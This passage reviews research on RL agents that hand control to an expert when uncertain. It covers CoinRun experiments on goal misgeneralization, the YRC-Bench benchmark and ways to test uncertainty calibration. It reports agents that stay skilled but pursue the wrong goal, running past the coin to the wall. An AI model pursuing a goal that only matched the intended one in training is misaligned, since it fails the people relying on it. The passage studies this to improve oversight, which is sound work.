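After training, an agent can hand control to an expert when its uncertainty score crosses a threshold. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this in CoinRun. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training but could be anywhere in the test. PPO agents trained this way run to the far right and ignore the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains skilled in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

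The expert was a second PPO agent, trained on the test levels. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose one action, and then the first agent resumed control. Reaching the coin earned 10 and any other outcome earned 0. Trinh and colleagues compared triggers for asking for help at equal request rates over 1,000 levels.

Five triggers used the actor's output: its entropy, highest probability, highest logit, and the probability or logit of the sampled action. Two others used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores each observation by its distance from that point. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

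| Trigger | When requests came | Return at equal request rates |
|---|---|---|
| Five action scores | Mostly at the far wall, after the agent had missed the coin | Above no help, below random requests |
| Deep SVDD on the agent's features | Throughout the level, unrelated to the coin | About equal to random requests |
| Deep SVDD on raw images | Not reported | Slightly above the action scores |
| Random requests | Throughout the level | Clearly above the action scores |

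The action scores did not differ significantly from one another. All of them raised the return, but the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. It asked after reaching the wall. In CoinRun an expert can still turn back from there, but an expert could not undo the fall of a robot that asked for help only after rolling down a staircase.

The request rates show that the action scores distinguished poorly between the new levels and the old. Trinh and colleagues set each threshold so that a certain share of training states would trigger a request, and almost the same share of test states did. For example, a threshold that flagged 20% of training states also flagged about 20% of test states. If the two rates match at every threshold, the AUROC is 0.5. The rates may be similar partly because most states in a test level look much like those in training, since only the coin has moved.

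### The missing coin

Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by using PPO to train two coordinators directly on the test levels, with access to the expert. At each step, the coordinator chose which agent would act. Both coordinators did far better than every other trigger, and better than the expert playing alone.

One coordinator, which received the raw image, called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when the coin was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal features, called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where an unaided agent often jumped over a coin.

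This suggests that the agent's features contain little or no information about the coin. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent could reach it without representing it. A score computed from such features cannot flag the coin's new position at any threshold. Trinh and colleagues conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture information that is not immediately relevant to reward. Their evidence comes from a single game and from what a coordinator learned to do. Training a small classifier to find the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

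### Handing over control in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, extended the question to a larger benchmark, YRC-Bench, named after "yield and request control". The benchmark has 3 grid worlds, 11 Procgen games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. The agents had learned with PPO in the grid worlds and Procgen games, and from demonstrations in the manipulation tasks. The test tasks were harder or contained new objects.

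The benchmark subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls, equal to a share $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step, $\bar R$. Suppose the expert alone collects a reward of 10 in 50 steps, so $\bar R=0.2$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the penalty is 0.1 per expert step. Using the expert for all 50 steps then gives a return of $10-5=5$, while an agent that collects a reward of 9 with 20 expert steps gets $9-2=7$. The benchmark repeats this at several values of $\alpha$ and reports the area under the curve of return against penalty.

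Unlike the CoinRun coordinators, the ordinary methods had their thresholds set without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation by letting a less trained copy of the agent ask the finished agent for help on the training tasks. Choices made this way were usually nearly as good as those based on true test performance. They left out environments where the simulation was a poor match, so the result may not hold generally.

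No trigger did best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and random requests for help at a well-chosen rate did best in several. Scores from the actor's output did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas in the CoinRun study Deep SVDD on internal features had done better. In the paper's appendix, however, Deep SVDD hands over control when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which is the reverse of the rule in the main text. If the experiments followed the appendix, the agent using Deep SVDD asked for help in its most familiar states, and the comparison is unfair to Deep SVDD.

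A simple threshold on the highest logit did as well as a coordinator trained on the test tasks in DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Thresholds on the actor's output also matched the trained coordinators in the Procgen game Climber. But a trained coordinator did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments. Giving the coordinator the raw observation improved its results in 15 of the 19 environments, which agrees with the CoinRun finding that the agent's own features leave out useful information.

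Random requests are hard to beat because uncertainty is only loosely related to the benefit of help. At a fixed cost per step, an agent should ask in state $s$ when

$$Q(s,a^{\text{expert}})-Q(s,a^{\text{agent}})>\alpha\bar R,$$

where both action values assume the same division of control afterwards. An uncertain agent gains nothing from help if all its options are equally good, or if the expert would do no better. A confident agent can gain a great deal, as when it is about to jump over the coin. Unfamiliarity and incompetence can come apart in the same way.

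None of these help-request or training experiments took place in a deployed system. The experts were programs that answered immediately and at a fixed penalty, whereas a human supervisor can be slow or inattentive. Akgül and colleagues name physical robots as the next step for EPPO.

### What a higher return can show

An increase in return shows that the whole agent worked better, but it is little evidence that the agent's uncertainty estimates have the right size. If EPPO's predicted standard deviations were all ten times too large, a $\kappa$ ten times smaller would produce exactly the same bonus. Help requests based on percentiles depend only on the order of the scores, so a badly scaled score triggers the same requests as a calibrated one.

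Return can show whether a score picks out the right states only if the experiment has a suitable control. For help-seeking, one such control is to request help at random at the same rate. In CoinRun, the action scores did worse than this control, though better than no help. For an exploration bonus, one could shuffle the bonuses among the states in each batch, which keeps their sizes but breaks their connection with particular states. If the agent still learned equally well, the gain would not depend on where the critic was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues compared EPPO with and without the bonus and showed that the bonus helped, but this comparison can't identify the reason.

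An agent can earn a poor return even when its uncertainty estimate is good. For example, a detector could correctly identify every unfamiliar background and still waste the expert's time if the agent can handle all of them without help. The return also depends on the penalty for asking for help, the expert's skill and the rule for handing control back to the agent.

Calibration requires a more direct test. An experimenter could freeze a policy in a simulator, start many episodes from each of several hundred states and measure each state's average return. If the critic's 90% intervals for those averages contained about 90% of the measured values, its epistemic uncertainty would be well calibrated across those states. Repeating the test with the same policy just after a change in friction would show whether EPPO's uncertainty rises where its value estimates have become wrong.
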